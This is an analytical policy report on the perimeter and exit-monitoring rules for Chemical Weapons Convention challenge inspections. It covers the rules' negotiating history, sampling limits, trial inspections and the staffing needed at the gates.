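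At private American sites, a government host team records the exits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The company may hear about the inspection later than the government does. Under the Bureau's regulations, officials notify the site once they have identified it and think notification appropriate, and they may post a notice there if they cannot deliver one to the owner and operator. The delay could help if the company was cheating and the government was not, since officials could start watching the gates from outside before the managers had any reason to clear the site. It would make no difference if the government ran the weapons programme itself.

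British guidance for defence contractors concentrates on secrecy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023) tells firms that a chemical weapons challenge inspection is very unlikely, but that they need contingency plans to protect classified assets if one occurs. Its section on these inspections does not mention recording vehicles. Britain may still be prepared, because the government could do the recording itself, as the American host team does. But a contractor that followed only this guidance might know how to cover its machines without knowing who was supposed to watch its gates. The March 2024 version also refers firms for help to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had broken up a year earlier.

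### Forbidding removal instead

Two nuclear arms treaties dealt with the same interval by banning movement. Under START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, and its 2010 successor, New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors named the base they wanted to see after arriving in the country. The host then had about an hour to stop missiles and other items subject to inspection from leaving that base. Removing one after that was itself a breach, whereas Part X lets a lorry leave a suspect site as long as the state records its exit. For declared chemical weapons stores, the Convention text on the OPCW's website does require the state to prevent any weapons from leaving, except for destruction. A ban is easiest to apply when both sides know which objects it covers. In a challenge inspection the state denies having any weapons, and the evidence could be a drum,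 a pump or a box of papers, so a ban broad enough to catch it might stop most of a working factory's deliveries. A narrower ban, covering only tankers and large closed lorries until the inspectors arrived, would be less disruptive. The state's own guards would still have to enforce it, and it would not cover part of the first day unless it took effect at the moment of notice.

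## What may inspectors do at the perimeter before they enter?

Once the inspection team reaches the perimeter, it can watch the exits, look inside departing lorries and take samples until the inspection ends. If the site is undeclared and the inspected state takes all the time it is allowed, the team can do this for six and a half days, including three days before it enters the site.

Part X divides this work into exit monitoring, which deals with traffic, and "perimeter activities", which involve using instruments and taking samples. Both may begin at the alternative or the final perimeter, whichever the team reaches first, so an unresolved dispute about the boundary does not delay them. The table follows paragraphs 25 to 31 and 35 to 37 in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

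| Activity | Paragraph | Does the state have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the vehicle exits | 26 | No |
| Keep traffic logs, and photograph and film exits and exit traffic | 26 | No |
| Go to any other part of the perimeter to check for exit activity | 26 | No, but an escort comes too |
| Inspect departing vehicles | 29 | No, but the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors see |
| Use approved monitoring instruments | 36 | No |
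| Take wipe, air, soil and effluent samples | 36 | No |
| Use extra sensors for exit monitoring | 27 | Yes |
| Use random selective access for exit monitoring | 27 | Yes |
| Analyse samples as part of exit monitoring | 27 | Yes |
| Enter buildings or structures in the perimeter band | 37 | Yes |
| Do anything else at the perimeter | 27, 36 | Yes |
| Search anything or anyone entering, people leaving, or personal passenger vehicles leaving | 30 | Not subject to inspection |

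According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the team has an "absolute right" to carry out the activities in paragraph 26 and to use the instruments and take the samples in paragraph 36. The analysis also resolves an apparent contradiction about equipment by explaining that the "sensors" that need consent do not include the approved monitoring instruments. An approved vapour detector would therefore need no consent, but an automatic number-plate reader would. The references to samples in paragraphs 27 and 36 are harder to reconcile. Paragraph 27 probably covers samples from the traffic, such as a wipe from a tanker's valve, and paragraph 36 those from the ground, air and water around the site.

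Inspectors have no power to close a gate, hold a vehicle or seize a load. In Tucker's Chamberlain scenario, little-used gates stay sealed except when somebody needs them, which requires the host's cooperation. Under paragraph 40, a flight over the site also needs consent.

### Working inside the band

The inspectors have to do all this in the perimeter band, which may be no more than 50 metres wide. According to the U.S. commentary, the limit is meant to keep them out of places outside the inspection site. Directional instruments must point inward for the same reason. A strict host might argue that this rule also covers cameras, so an inspector could film a lorry as it approached the line but not keep filming it down the public road.

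The band moves with the perimeter. If the state has moved the perimeter 50 metres beyond the fence, the inspectors may be standing beside an open road instead of at a barrier, and lorries will reach them at driving speed. In practice, the host's officials then have to flag the lorries down. At a declared facility, the state may choose to place the band inside the perimeter or on both sides of it. The American explanation is that these facilities usually have fewer secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

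The right to visit the rest of the perimeter matters because a fence can have a gap in it. If Chamberlain were square, its boundary would be 6.7 km long and would take about an hour and 40 minutes to patrol on foot. A small lorry could leave through a gap in much less time. The patrol also needs an escort, and Part X sets no deadline for providing one.

Watching the gates properly takes a lot of people. The Chamberlain team posts two inspectors at each of two road gates and sets up another post on a highway bridge overlooking the riverside fence (the bridge would have to fall within the band). If that post also has two people, six are on duty at any moment. Tucker's experts expected inspectors to spend eight hours in every 24 on active inspection, so the three posts would occupy 18 of the team's 30 members. The team can spare them during the wait, when most of them have little else to do.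 Once the team goes in, the gates still have to be watched, but the same 18 people are also needed to search buildings and interview staff.

Cameras could replace some of these people, but most of the approved equipment is portable. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) includes binoculars, night-vision scopes, portable camcorders and hand-held radios for inspectors patrolling the perimeter, but no fixed surveillance camera. A camcorder battery has to last only an hour and a half, so continuous filming would need spare batteries or a power supply at each gate. The list also allows digital cameras, which the OPCW still excluded in 2002. They must store pictures on a removable card and keep no data once the card is out, so the host can check that an inspector is not carrying anything away in the camera. The imaginary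 team of 2002 had six tonnes of equipment, including four still cameras but no video camera, even though it had the right to film the exits.

### One lorry at the gate

Suppose that a plant lorry carrying 40 drums and two wooden crates reaches Chamberlain's main gate at 10:00 on 4 July (+41).

The inspectors write down each vehicle's type and number plate, the gate it uses and the time. They also take photographs with an approved camera that stamps the date and time on them. They don't need permission for any of this.

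Next they ask to see the cargo manifest and look in the back of the lorry. The imaginary team has instructions to negotiate for inspection of the cargo bays of all departing vehicles, vessels and aircraft. It must negotiate because paragraph 29 gives a right to inspect "vehicular traffic" on a managed access basis. According to the U.S. commentary, American negotiators insisted on that phrase instead of "vehicles" so that inspectors would have no right to inspect each vehicle. The host could therefore let this lorry leave uninspected and offer the next one for inspection.

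In this case the host's official opens the rear doors. The inspectors can see the drums, which the manifest lists as herbicide. The official lets an inspector hold a vapour detector near the lids and take a wipe sample from one drum. He refuses to open the crates, which he says contain equipment for the Ministry of Defence.

As elsewhere under managed access, a state that refuses must make every reasonable effort to show that the load has nothing to do with the suspicion, but it does not have to reveal what the crates contain. Lifting part of a cover might be enough, and paragraph 50 allows other methods.

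The OPCW list of approved equipment gives inspectors several ways to examine a closed crate. They could weigh it, since the approved scales go up to 10 tonnes. They could also X-ray it, or use a neutron instrument to identify the chemical elements inside. The official may dislike the X-ray because it could show exactly what the ministry wants to hide. But he might accept a test that showed only whether the crate held a liquid, or contained phosphorus or chlorine.

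He could also send the crates back into the site under the inspectors' seals until the team enters. The OPCW's specification calls for a seal that would take more than 150 hours to rebuild without detection, and entry is at most 67 hours away. This looks like the best compromise because the ministry keeps its secret for now and the possible evidence stays on site, although the delivery will be late.

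If the official turns down every alternative, the lorry can still leave. The inspectors can report what they asked for, what he refused and what he offered instead, but they may never learn why he refused. On the American reading, a state that invokes national security to limit access must have a legitimate reason but need not state it. A violator could probably get two crates out this way, but it would have more trouble explaining 20 refusals in a row for lorries from the same building.

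### When there are too many lorries

Under paragraph 31, exit monitoring may not "unreasonably hamper or delay" the facility's normal operation, but the paragraph does not define "unreasonably". If 12 lorries leave in an hour and a search takes 15 minutes, one pair of inspectors can search four of them. The other eight must wait or go unsearched, and the plant's managers could fairly complain about a long wait. The limit protects only normal operation, which helps the inspectors a little. Most of Chamberlain works from 6:00 to 19:00 on five days a week, so a queue of lorries at 2:00 on a Sunday would be hard to describe as normal.

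One way to allocate searches is random selective access, in which the inspectors choose which vehicles to open, up to an agreed number or percentage, and the host cannot know the choice in advance. Random searches are much more likely to catch the removal of a stockpile than of a box of papers. Suppose the inspectors search one lorry in three, chosen at random, and a search always finds what is there. A violator with a single incriminating load has a two-in-three chance of getting it out. If the evidence fills six lorries, the chance that all six get out unsearched is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.

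The calculation doesn't hold if the host can refuse the searches it fears. The two sides would need to agree beforehand that a selected lorry must either be opened for inspection or go back inside. Tucker's experts thought random selection worked best where buildings looked the same from outside and had the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Closed lorries from one factory are reasonably close to that, but if the traffic is a mixture of tankers, skips and delivery vans, the inspectors would do better to choose the tankers.

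### What leaves without a search

Under paragraph 30, "personnel and personal passenger vehicles exiting the site are not subject to inspection". The paragraph also exempts everyone and everything entering. The American negotiators were concerned about constitutional limits on searches.

Whether inspectors may inspect a vehicle depends more on who owns it than on its size. The U.S. commentary takes "personal passenger vehicles", which are exempt from inspection, to include cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles that belong to individuals, but not government, military or commercial vehicles of any type. Inspectors may therefore inspect a colonel's staff car but not a worker's own pickup truck, even if a tarpaulin covers the back. Inspectors and the inspected state could disagree about whether a car that a manager leases through the company is exempt.

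If 100 workers each drove 200 kg out in these vehicles, they would remove 20 tonnes, about one large lorry load. Munitions are unlikely to be moved this way, because all 100 people would have to take part and keep quiet about it. But one trusted employee could carry out documents, computer disks or small pieces of laboratory equipment in a briefcase. During a trial inspection at a chemical plant, inspectors had to deal with dozens of vehicles leaving at once.

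The exemption covers only searches, so inspectors can still log and photograph private cars and compare their number with the size of the shift. They could also compare what they see with the state's own log from the previous night. If 40 camper vans left a plant where most people drive small cars, the team would want to know why, even though it could not search them.

Inspectors also have reason to watch incoming traffic, because a site's managers might bring in tankers of bleach to clean a reactor, or innocent-looking equipment to replace what they removed. Paragraph 26 mentions photographs and films of "exits and exit traffic", so a host could object to pictures of arrivals, but it could hardly stop an inspector at the gate from noticing a tanker and asking about it later.

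### What samples can show

Perimeter sampling gives inspectors their only direct chemical evidence before they enter. Tucker's experts said only that it "might be significant in some cases". How much inspectors can learn from it depends on what the site was doing and how recently.

An air sample can detect a volatile chemical that is escaping when the sample is taken. The nerve agent sarin evaporates readily, but VX, another nerve agent, hardly evaporates, so an air sample taken tens of metres from the building would probably miss it. Inspectors can sample on the downwind side, and should take a second sample upwind to check that the chemical is not coming from a neighbouring site. But managers who know inspectors are outside can stop production, and a plant with good filters may release very little even when running.

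Chemical traces last longer in soil and effluent. Sarin reacts with water to form isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid. The first compound is fairly specific to sarin. Methylphosphonic acid lasts longer but is less informative, because VX, some other nerve agents and certain flame retardants also break down into it. Finding it in a ditch would give inspectors a reason to question the plant, which might have a legitimate explanation.

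Effluent is useful because a factory has to dispose of its waste. But inspectors can sample it only where it is accessible in the band, and a covered drain might count as a structure that they need permission to open. Chamberlain's waste-treatment plant also handles waste from other chemical works in the area, so a suspicious compound in the outflow would not prove that anyone at Chamberlain had made it.

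Sealed munitions may leave no trace outside the fence, so clean samples are very weak evidence that none are stored inside, and only limited evidence that none are produced there.

### Few samples and a partial answer

According to Tucker, the OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could realistically collect and analyse at most seven samples on site during a challenge inspection, made up of two environmental samples (soil or wipes), two or three liquid samples and one or two waste water samples. If the team used both environmental samples on Chamberlain's boundary, it would have one for about every 3.4 km and none left for the buildings. Inspectors therefore have to choose places where a trace is likely, such as a drain or a low spot downhill from the suspect building.

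The main instrument is a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer (GC-MS), which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies each one from the masses of its fragments. In 2002, unpacking, calibrating and testing the laboratory took four to six hours. Some compounds need chemical treatment before the instrument can detect them, which adds time. The experts advised collecting samples at least 48 hours before the end of the inspection so that inspectors would have the results before leaving.

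Those delays are a good reason to start at the perimeter. At Chamberlain, the team arrived at +33. If it had set up the laboratory in six hours and allowed 48 more for analysis, it would have had its first results by +87. That was 21 hours before it could enter, early enough to help it decide which buildings to visit first.

The results may still be incomplete, because OPCW teams use "blinding" software that hides part of them to protect commercial secrets. In 2002 the software had five levels, which the two sides had to negotiate. At the strictest level, the chemist saw only a yes or no on whether the sample contained a Schedule 1 chemical, one on the treaty's list of warfare agents and their closest relatives. The chemist could not see which chemical it was, how well it matched the reference data, or whether the machine was working properly.

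The imaginary team brought only one GC-MS, and once it had agreed to a level of blinding, it could not easily change that level on the same machine. If it had accepted strict blinding to get quick results from soil outside the fence, it might have had to use the same setting for a leaking drum inside. The experts preferred that the team offer to run every analysis in front of the host's officials instead of hiding the data from the chemist.

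The software also ignored chemicals not on the treaty's lists, so a new agent could go unnoticed unless the team sent the sample to an outside laboratory. Member states narrowed this gap in 2019 by adding the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, but a violator could still develop an unlisted agent.

### What has changed since 2002

The equipment should now be faster to set up. The OPCW's 2010 specification requires a GC-MS that two people can have ready within three hours, and preferably within one. The specification still requires blinding software and the ability to show only whether relevant chemicals are present. The software must now also be "dual-mode", which probably makes it easier to switch between blinded and open results on one machine, though the host would still have to agree to the switch.

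The OPCW's 2025 readiness note describes a deployable laboratory for on-site analysis and a network of designated laboratories for off-site analysis. Ten people practised setting up and running the mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic in December 2024. The note doesn't update the number of samples a team can handle, so the limit of seven may be out of date. However, nobody has published a better figure from a real challenge inspection. Outside laboratories can test for far more chemicals, but their results would probably come too late to guide the search. According to Tucker, the draft final report is due 20 days after the inspection, which allows time for their work.

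The 2010 list still governed what equipment inspectors could bring in April 2026, when the OPCW announced its latest purchases in its *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves…* (2026): a magnifying glass, a bag, a head torch and an Apple AirTag. The OPCW's 2025 notice of the same name listed more equipment that would be useful at the perimeter, including a pulsed X-ray system and an add-on that improves a hand-held chemical weapons detector.

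These notices matter legally because every government is entitled to examine each item and learn how it works before inspectors use it on that government's territory. A government that does not get the chance may refuse the item. It may also exclude equipment that does not match the approved description or lacks the right authentication documents, so the right to use instruments at the perimeter is not absolute.

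The AirTag could cause this sort of trouble. The OPCW classes it as GPS equipment and considers that it meets the 2010 specification. But that specification requires GPS equipment to be incapable of emitting signals, and an AirTag works by emitting them. A host that wanted to prolong the equipment check by an hour could reasonably cite this conflict.

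## Why did the negotiators write the rules this way?

The perimeter rules came out of eight years of negotiations over how much access governments would allow to their own territory to enforce a chemical weapons ban they all said they supported. The talks took place at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that had 39 members by 1991. The United States began this part of the negotiations by demanding inspections on short notice, and later did as much as any other country to limit their scope.

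### From an open invitation to a five-day wait

On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush brought a draft treaty to Geneva (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting*, 1984). Each member would let international inspectors into any of its military, government-owned or government-controlled facilities on short notice, which Bush called an "open invitation". He argued that inspectors could fairly easily confirm that a state had destroyed the weapons and plants it declared, but would find it hard to know whether it had declared them all. He thought only the risk of detection would deter a state from hiding some. He admitted that every government had secrets and that openness would have drawbacks, which he said the United States would accept.

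The offer was probably less even-handed than it sounded. The Soviet state owned nearly all Soviet industry, so Bush's formula would have opened almost every chemical plant in the Soviet Union while leaving out private plants in the United States. Even so, the Conference was still working from a text based on the American draft seven years later, according to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress.

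By 1989 the negotiators had drafted a stronger version but had not agreed to it. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes the outcome of that year's consultations as a right to inspection "anywhere, at any time and without delay", with no right of refusal. The inspected state could propose alternatives to full access, but the text did not settle whether that state would negotiate with the inspectors or with the government accusing it, or who would decide if they disagreed. Part X later settled both points for the boundary and gave the inspected state the final decision.

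Britain meanwhile tried to show that a government could admit inspectors and still keep its secrets. A defence minister told Parliament that Britain had run six practice inspections at its own facilities over two years and was the first country to do practical work of this kind (Hansard, 1990). The government sent its analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (United Kingdom, 1990), dated 11 July, to Geneva. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, explained the approach that December in *Inspections on Request* (1990). He advised officials to decide in advance the least they must hide at each site, and then to offer more access step by step until they reached that limit. This approach, called managed access, made the British confident enough to support inspections anywhere.

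Not everyone was persuaded. Johan Molander, deputy head of the Swedish delegation, described the 1990 talks in the same issue of the bulletin that published Cooper's article. A British minister had told the Conference that the United Kingdom could grant access to any site on its territory. France, the Soviet Union and most other Western and East European delegations seemed to agree, but China and the United States did not join them. China wanted to limit inspections to places "relevant" to the Convention and to have the treaty organisation approve each request. The United States was reviewing its policy and gave no firm view all year, and its allies feared that it would eventually ask for a right of refusal. Molander complained that the United States, which had proposed the idea in 1984, was now "not taking yes for an answer".

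The United States responded on 15 July 1991 by submitting a recommended text for Article IX with Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists the paper. Ten days later a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government still supported challenge inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that intrusive inspections would be an essential part of the treaty, but he did not repeat the phrase, according to Hansard (1991). He also described the paper as a set of American proposals that Britain had co-sponsored. This looks like a retreat from what Britain had said the year before. Hogg did not list the paper's terms, so his answers do not show which of the perimeter rules it contained.

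In June 1991 the Conference on Disarmament told its chemical weapons committee to aim for a final agreement by 1992, which left about a year to settle the matter. The Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 22 June, already has every perimeter rule described in earlier sections, with the same distances and deadlines. Later changes to Part X were small. For example, the draft required challenge inspectors to come from the organisation's "full-time" staff, and the Chemical Weapons Convention as adopted leaves out that word. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993.

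### What each rule replaced

The 1992 draft does not give reasons for its rules or say who proposed them. Some reasons come from the U.S. government's later commentary on the treaty, and others are inferences from what governments were saying at the time.

| Rule in the 1992 draft | Earlier position | Who wanted the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative perimeter | In 1989 the state could propose alternatives to full access, but nobody had settled who would decide | The United States wanted freedom to move the line; the original proposer is unclear | Constitutional limits, according to the U.S. government; protecting secrets is an inference |
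| Up to 108 hours before entry | "Without delay" (1989) | Unclear, though the United States was looking for ways to limit inspections | A compromise between detection and secrecy, according to Asada; the choice of 108 hours is unexplained |
| Self-monitoring from +12 | Not part of Bush's 1984 proposal as he presented it | Unclear | To record removals during the wait; the reason for relying on the suspect state is an inference |
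| Perimeter band of up to 50 metres | Not part of Bush's proposal as he presented it | Unclear | To keep inspectors out of neighbouring places, according to the U.S. government |
| No searches of people or private cars | Inspection "anywhere", with no such exemption in Bush's speech | American negotiators | Constitutional limits on searches, according to the U.S. government |

The negotiators probably accepted self-monitoring as second best. They had allowed the inspected state up to 36 hours to bring the team to an undeclared site, and until the team arrived, only people already in the country could watch the gates. The state's own officials were the obvious choice. A government worried about foreign observers would also have preferred them, although nobody seems to have given that as the reason.

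### Secrets and the long wait

A right to inspect anywhere covers places that have nothing to do with chemistry. Cooper mentions nuclear missile assembly plants, communications facilities and military command complexes. Even the existence of some of these sites might be secret, but he thought a government could not plausibly deny that a site existed once another state had asked to inspect it. Officials also worried about what the requesting state's observer might learn.

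Greco reports that the American administration had begun to question mandatory inspections mainly because it feared leaking military secrets. Some developing countries gave the same reason for resisting intrusive checks. A wait before entry gives officials time to protect such secrets, but the British work doesn't clearly support a wait of several days. Cooper wanted governments to prepare a plan for each sensitive site in advance, and he warned against making inspectors' lives as difficult as possible. A government that followed his advice would need much less time after the request arrived, so the long wait mainly helps governments that have not prepared or that have more to hide than they admit.

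The drafters probably built the 108-hour limit from the steps of the procedure, because it equals the time allowed for reaching the site plus the time allowed for arguing about the boundary. It does not seem to come from any estimate of how long evidence lasts. The drafters gave declared facilities a faster timetable. The idea of treating these facilities differently was by then at least ten months old, since the United States had submitted a separate paper on challenge inspections at declared facilities in August 1991.

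The main Western chemical industry associations supported the treaty but wanted safeguards for confidential business information, and their representatives met the negotiators in Geneva in late June 1991. Two rules in Part X fit their concerns: the state may limit sample analysis to chemicals covered by the treaty, and exit monitoring may not unreasonably delay normal operation. Industry pressure may have led to either rule, but this is an inference. Greco traces the treaty's separate annex on confidentiality to a 1989 French proposal.

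### Why private cars are exempt

The American negotiators' constitutional concern was the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and their property against unreasonable searches and normally requires a warrant based on probable cause. Bush's 1984 offer had largely avoided the problem because it covered facilities that the government owned or controlled. Once the right to inspect extended to "any facility or location", it also covered private companies and the people who worked for them. A foreign government's suspicion about a factory would be a weak basis for searching a particular employee's car.

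Masahiko Asada points out in his chapter of Thakur and Haru that a state cannot normally use its own constitution as an excuse for breaking a treaty. An American president might therefore have had to choose between breaching the Convention and breaching the Constitution, so the drafters wrote an exception into the treaty. Paragraph 41 of Part X requires the inspected state to allow the greatest degree of access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" about property rights or searches and seizures. Other countries have similar protections, so the United States was not the only state that could use the clause. Asada worries that a state could use it to refuse some access and still claim to have complied.

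The exemption for private cars goes further than paragraph 41, because it applies even in countries whose constitutions would allow the search. The drafters may have wanted one rule for every member, and may also have wanted to avoid searching hundreds of cars at the end of a shift. Constitutional limits on searches don't explain why vehicles entering the site, including government lorries, are also exempt. The most likely explanation is that the drafters were thinking about evidence leaving and gave little weight to what a state might bring in to clean up the site.

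### Fear of abusive requests

Smaller states worried instead that a powerful rival would use an accusation to get its own people into their territory. According to Molander's article, non-aligned governments (those outside the Cold War blocs) would accept mandatory inspections if the treaty organisation ran them, rather than the requesting state's observer. Pakistan told the Conference in August 1990 that the extra, less accusatory inspections suggested by Britain and Germany could become "disguised challenge inspections" and politicise the organisation's staff.

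China's remedy was to require the organisation to approve each inspection in advance. Molander thought this would ruin the system. He expected a political body to take time to decide, which the accused state could use to clear out the site. The body would also have no independent information about whether a site was relevant, so its members would vote according to which governments they liked. Under the final treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote to block it, so a member who is absent or abstains helps the inspection go ahead.

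The alternative perimeter gives the accused state some further protection against a rival that draws its perimeter to put inspectors right next to a secret building. This protection would have made the right to inspect anywhere easier to accept, though the drafters may not have had it in mind.

### Was the compromise worth it?

Bush told the Conference that the opportunity for undetected violations was the undoing of arms control, and critics can point out that the final rules leave a large one. Molander had objected to the Chinese plan because it gave a guilty state time to clear its site. Part X avoids a long debate in the Council, but the state can still have 48 hours before any inspector reaches the gates of an undeclared site. Asada, who is fairly sympathetic to the system as a whole, calls the state's own exit monitoring "utterly meaningless" if that state intends to conceal a violation.

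The small quantities involved make this worse. Asada describes a common standard under which verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time for other states to respond. Some US senators wanted to set the threshold for military significance at one tonne of chemical agent, and the negotiators in Geneva reportedly had a similar figure in mind. A tonne of sarin would fill about five 200-litre drums, which one small lorry could remove on the first day, before anyone had to keep a log.

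The compromise was arguably better than what governments would otherwise have accepted. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe also provided for challenge inspections, but the inspected state could refuse one if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no forbidden equipment, according to Greco. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no challenge inspections of undeclared sites at all. The United States was leaning towards a right of refusal and China was asking for prior approval, so the negotiators could easily have ended up with something similar. Instead, they kept the obligation to let inspectors in and gave way on the timing. For a production plant this was a reasonable trade, because traces of agent can remain in a reaction vessel after days of cleaning.

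Even this version was too strong for the US Congress. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention allows the President to deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Asada concludes that using this power would breach the Convention. The same Congress seems unlikely to have accepted inspectors at the door within a day.

But this defence justifies the delay before entry better than the delay before exit monitoring. A government needs time to cover a missile before inspectors enter the building. It has much less to fear from someone at the gate writing down number plates, although the traffic at a secret base might reveal a little about its work. The US Constitution does not seem to be an obstacle either, since logging a lorry is hardly a search. The drafters could probably have required a log of departing vehicles from the moment of notice without losing American or Chinese support.

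They also expected governments to use the system. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who writes as one of the Convention's drafters, recalls in Thakur and Haru that some people in 1992 expected at least three or four requests a year. There have been none. Asada suggests several reasons why the United States has made no request, including fear of a retaliatory request, the risk of exposing intelligence sources and the state of its relations with the accused country. A stricter perimeter would not have removed any of these. He also thinks Washington worries that an inspection that found nothing would make a guilty state look innocent. The compromise probably adds to that risk, because a state that has had two days to empty a warehouse is more likely to pass.

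## What have trial inspections and real stand-offs shown?

The practical evidence on the perimeter rules comes from exercises and a 1991 stand-off in Iraq, before the Convention existed. The exercises show fairly clearly that watching the gates takes more people than most teams have, but they show much less about whether a team could catch someone who was really trying to get evidence out.

### What the exercises covered

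Britain's six practice inspections came first. Britain submitted its analysis of the results in July 1990, almost two years before the draft treaty that set out the present perimeter rules. The inspections are therefore very unlikely to have tested the current deadlines.

John Walker of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office presented the lessons of the British trials at Tucker's 2002 workshop. He thought that a host could find a way to give inspectors some form of access to even the most sensitive building. When hosts seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that they were being steered. Walker advised inspectors to stay alert to evasion, but none of his lessons concerns gates, vehicles or the perimeter.

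By then Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials, some with OPCW staff taking part. All of these used teams of only about ten people, according to Tucker, who organised the workshop largely because a real inspection of a big site could need many more. In the Brazilian trial some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. That would be a particular problem at a gate, where an inspector has to read a manifest and question a driver while other lorries wait.

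The OPCW has held larger exercises of its own. The sixth was in Thailand in 2011, after others in Brazil, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Australia played the requesting state and handed its request to the Director-General at 10:00 on a Thursday. The OPCW kept the hour of the launch secret from its headquarters staff to test them realistically, although everyone had known the dates of the fieldwork for some time (OPCW 2011). The 25 inspectors arrived the following Monday without knowing the details of the scenario.

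The fieldwork lasted five days, or at most 120 hours. That is long enough to inspect a declared plant, where the inspectors could enter at +27, stay for 84 hours and finish by +111. It is too short for an undeclared site whose government takes all the time it is allowed, because the inspectors would enter at +108 and have 12 hours left. The exercise therefore cannot have tested the long wait outside the fence from start to finish.

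American exercises mostly train the people who would host inspectors. The U.S. Army's *Dugway exercise prepares U.S. for chemical treaty challenge* (2018) describes one at a proving ground in Utah, where Defense Threat Reduction Agency staff played two OPCW teams. They inspected buildings, took and analysed samples, interviewed people and reviewed documents. No foreigners took part. At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, the U.S. Army trained a team that would help a base under inspection. Neither account mentions the perimeter.

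The exception is RAF Mildenhall, a base in England that the US Air Force uses. Thornton's *RAF Mildenhall prepares for in-depth CWC inspection*, a photograph caption, records that American and British staff tested an exit control point there, but does not report how well it worked. The base has to be able to support round-the-clock operations for nine days, which is a sensible planning figure because the longest inspection the treaty allows without an extension takes eight and a half days, including the minimum notice period.

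| Exercise | Date | Size | What the published accounts record about exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six British government sites | Two years to 1990 | Not given | Nothing in the defence minister's answer to Parliament or in Walker's lessons |
| Unnamed commercial chemical plant | 2002 or earlier | Not given | Inspectors could not check every vehicle at a shift change |
| Chemical plant outside Bangkok | 31 October to 4 November 2011 | 25 inspectors | Nothing; both announcements came before the fieldwork |
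| RAF Mildenhall | 29 June 2015 (the photograph's reference number suggests 2016) | Not given | Staff tested an exit control point |
| Dugway | 9 to 16 August 2018 | About 65 staff | Nothing |
| Aberdeen | 13 to 15 September, year not given | Not given | Nothing |

This evidence is weak. The hosts were willing participants with no weapons to hide, and several of the accounts come from their own press offices. Nobody has published figures for how much a host tried to smuggle out during an exercise and how much of it the inspectors caught.

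An exercise could easily test how much a host can smuggle past the gates. The organisers could give the host's staff 20 marked drums and a box of papers and tell them to get as much out as possible. Exercises can include players with secret instructions. In one British trial, the person playing the requesting state's observer had been secretly told to collect intelligence. The hosts shut him in a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

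The inspectors may also be out of practice. The OPCW's 2025 account of a year's training lists courses on interviewing, diplomatic negotiation, breathing apparatus and using a bullet-wound kit, but no separate course on exit monitoring. A workshop on the practical side of challenge inspections may have covered it. Inspectors can normally serve at most seven years, so those who went to Thailand in 2011 should have left by about 2018, unless the organisation has rehired them.

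### The shift change

The only published finding about exits comes from a trial at a commercial chemical plant. Tucker's proceedings do not name the plant or date the trial. The inspection coincided with a change of shift, and dozens of vehicles left the site at once. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tanker lorries containing chemicals and large lorries carrying drums.

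The inspectors had little choice but to search selectively. If 60 vehicles had left and each search had taken 15 minutes, one pair of inspectors would have needed 15 hours to search them all. Most of the vehicles were probably workers' own cars, which the treaty now exempts from inspection anyway. Starting with the tankers and drums was also the right priority for a suspected stockpile of chemical agent.

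But sorting vehicles by size gives a violator an obvious way to get past the inspectors. A company van is not exempt, and it could carry out several drums or a piece of laboratory equipment during the rush. The proceedings do not record whether anyone at the plant tried this, so it is unclear what, if anything, the overwhelmed inspectors missed.

Even keeping a log would be difficult. If half of the imaginary Chamberlain plant's roughly 600 workers drove home alone within 20 minutes, through two road gates, a car would pass each gate every eight seconds. Two people with clipboards could not write down number plates that fast, though a video camera could record them. The host could help by sending all its commercial vehicles through one gate, or by holding them back for half an hour while the cars left. The inspectors would have to ask for the half-hour delay, but the host could hardly call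 it unreasonable.

### How many inspectors do the gates need?

Chamberlain's three posts, at two road gates and on the bridge, take 18 of the 30 inspectors, with two people at each post in three eight-hour shifts. The general formula is:

inspectors needed = posts × people per post × (24 ÷ hours each person is on duty per day)

A foot patrol along the fence counts as another post. The table applies the formula to Chamberlain and to a larger site.

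| Posts | Two people, 8 hours a day | Two people, 12 hours a day | One person, 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Chamberlain as planned) | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 (all four Chamberlain gates and the bridge) | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 (a large base) | 60 | 40 | 30 |

If the host in Chamberlain's scenario refused to seal any gates, watching them would occupy the entire inspection team. A base with ten gates would need 60 people, out of the roughly 200 inspectors the OPCW had in 2002. In the scenario, the OPCW struggles to find airline seats for 30 people and has to cut routine inspections to pay for the trip. Deutsch writes that the real OPCW's budget crisis may force it to pause its work destroying banned munitions in Syria.

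The formula also shows why the early national trials could not establish much. A team of ten can staff only one post around the clock, leaving four people for all other work. The 25 inspectors in Thailand could have staffed four posts, with one person left over.

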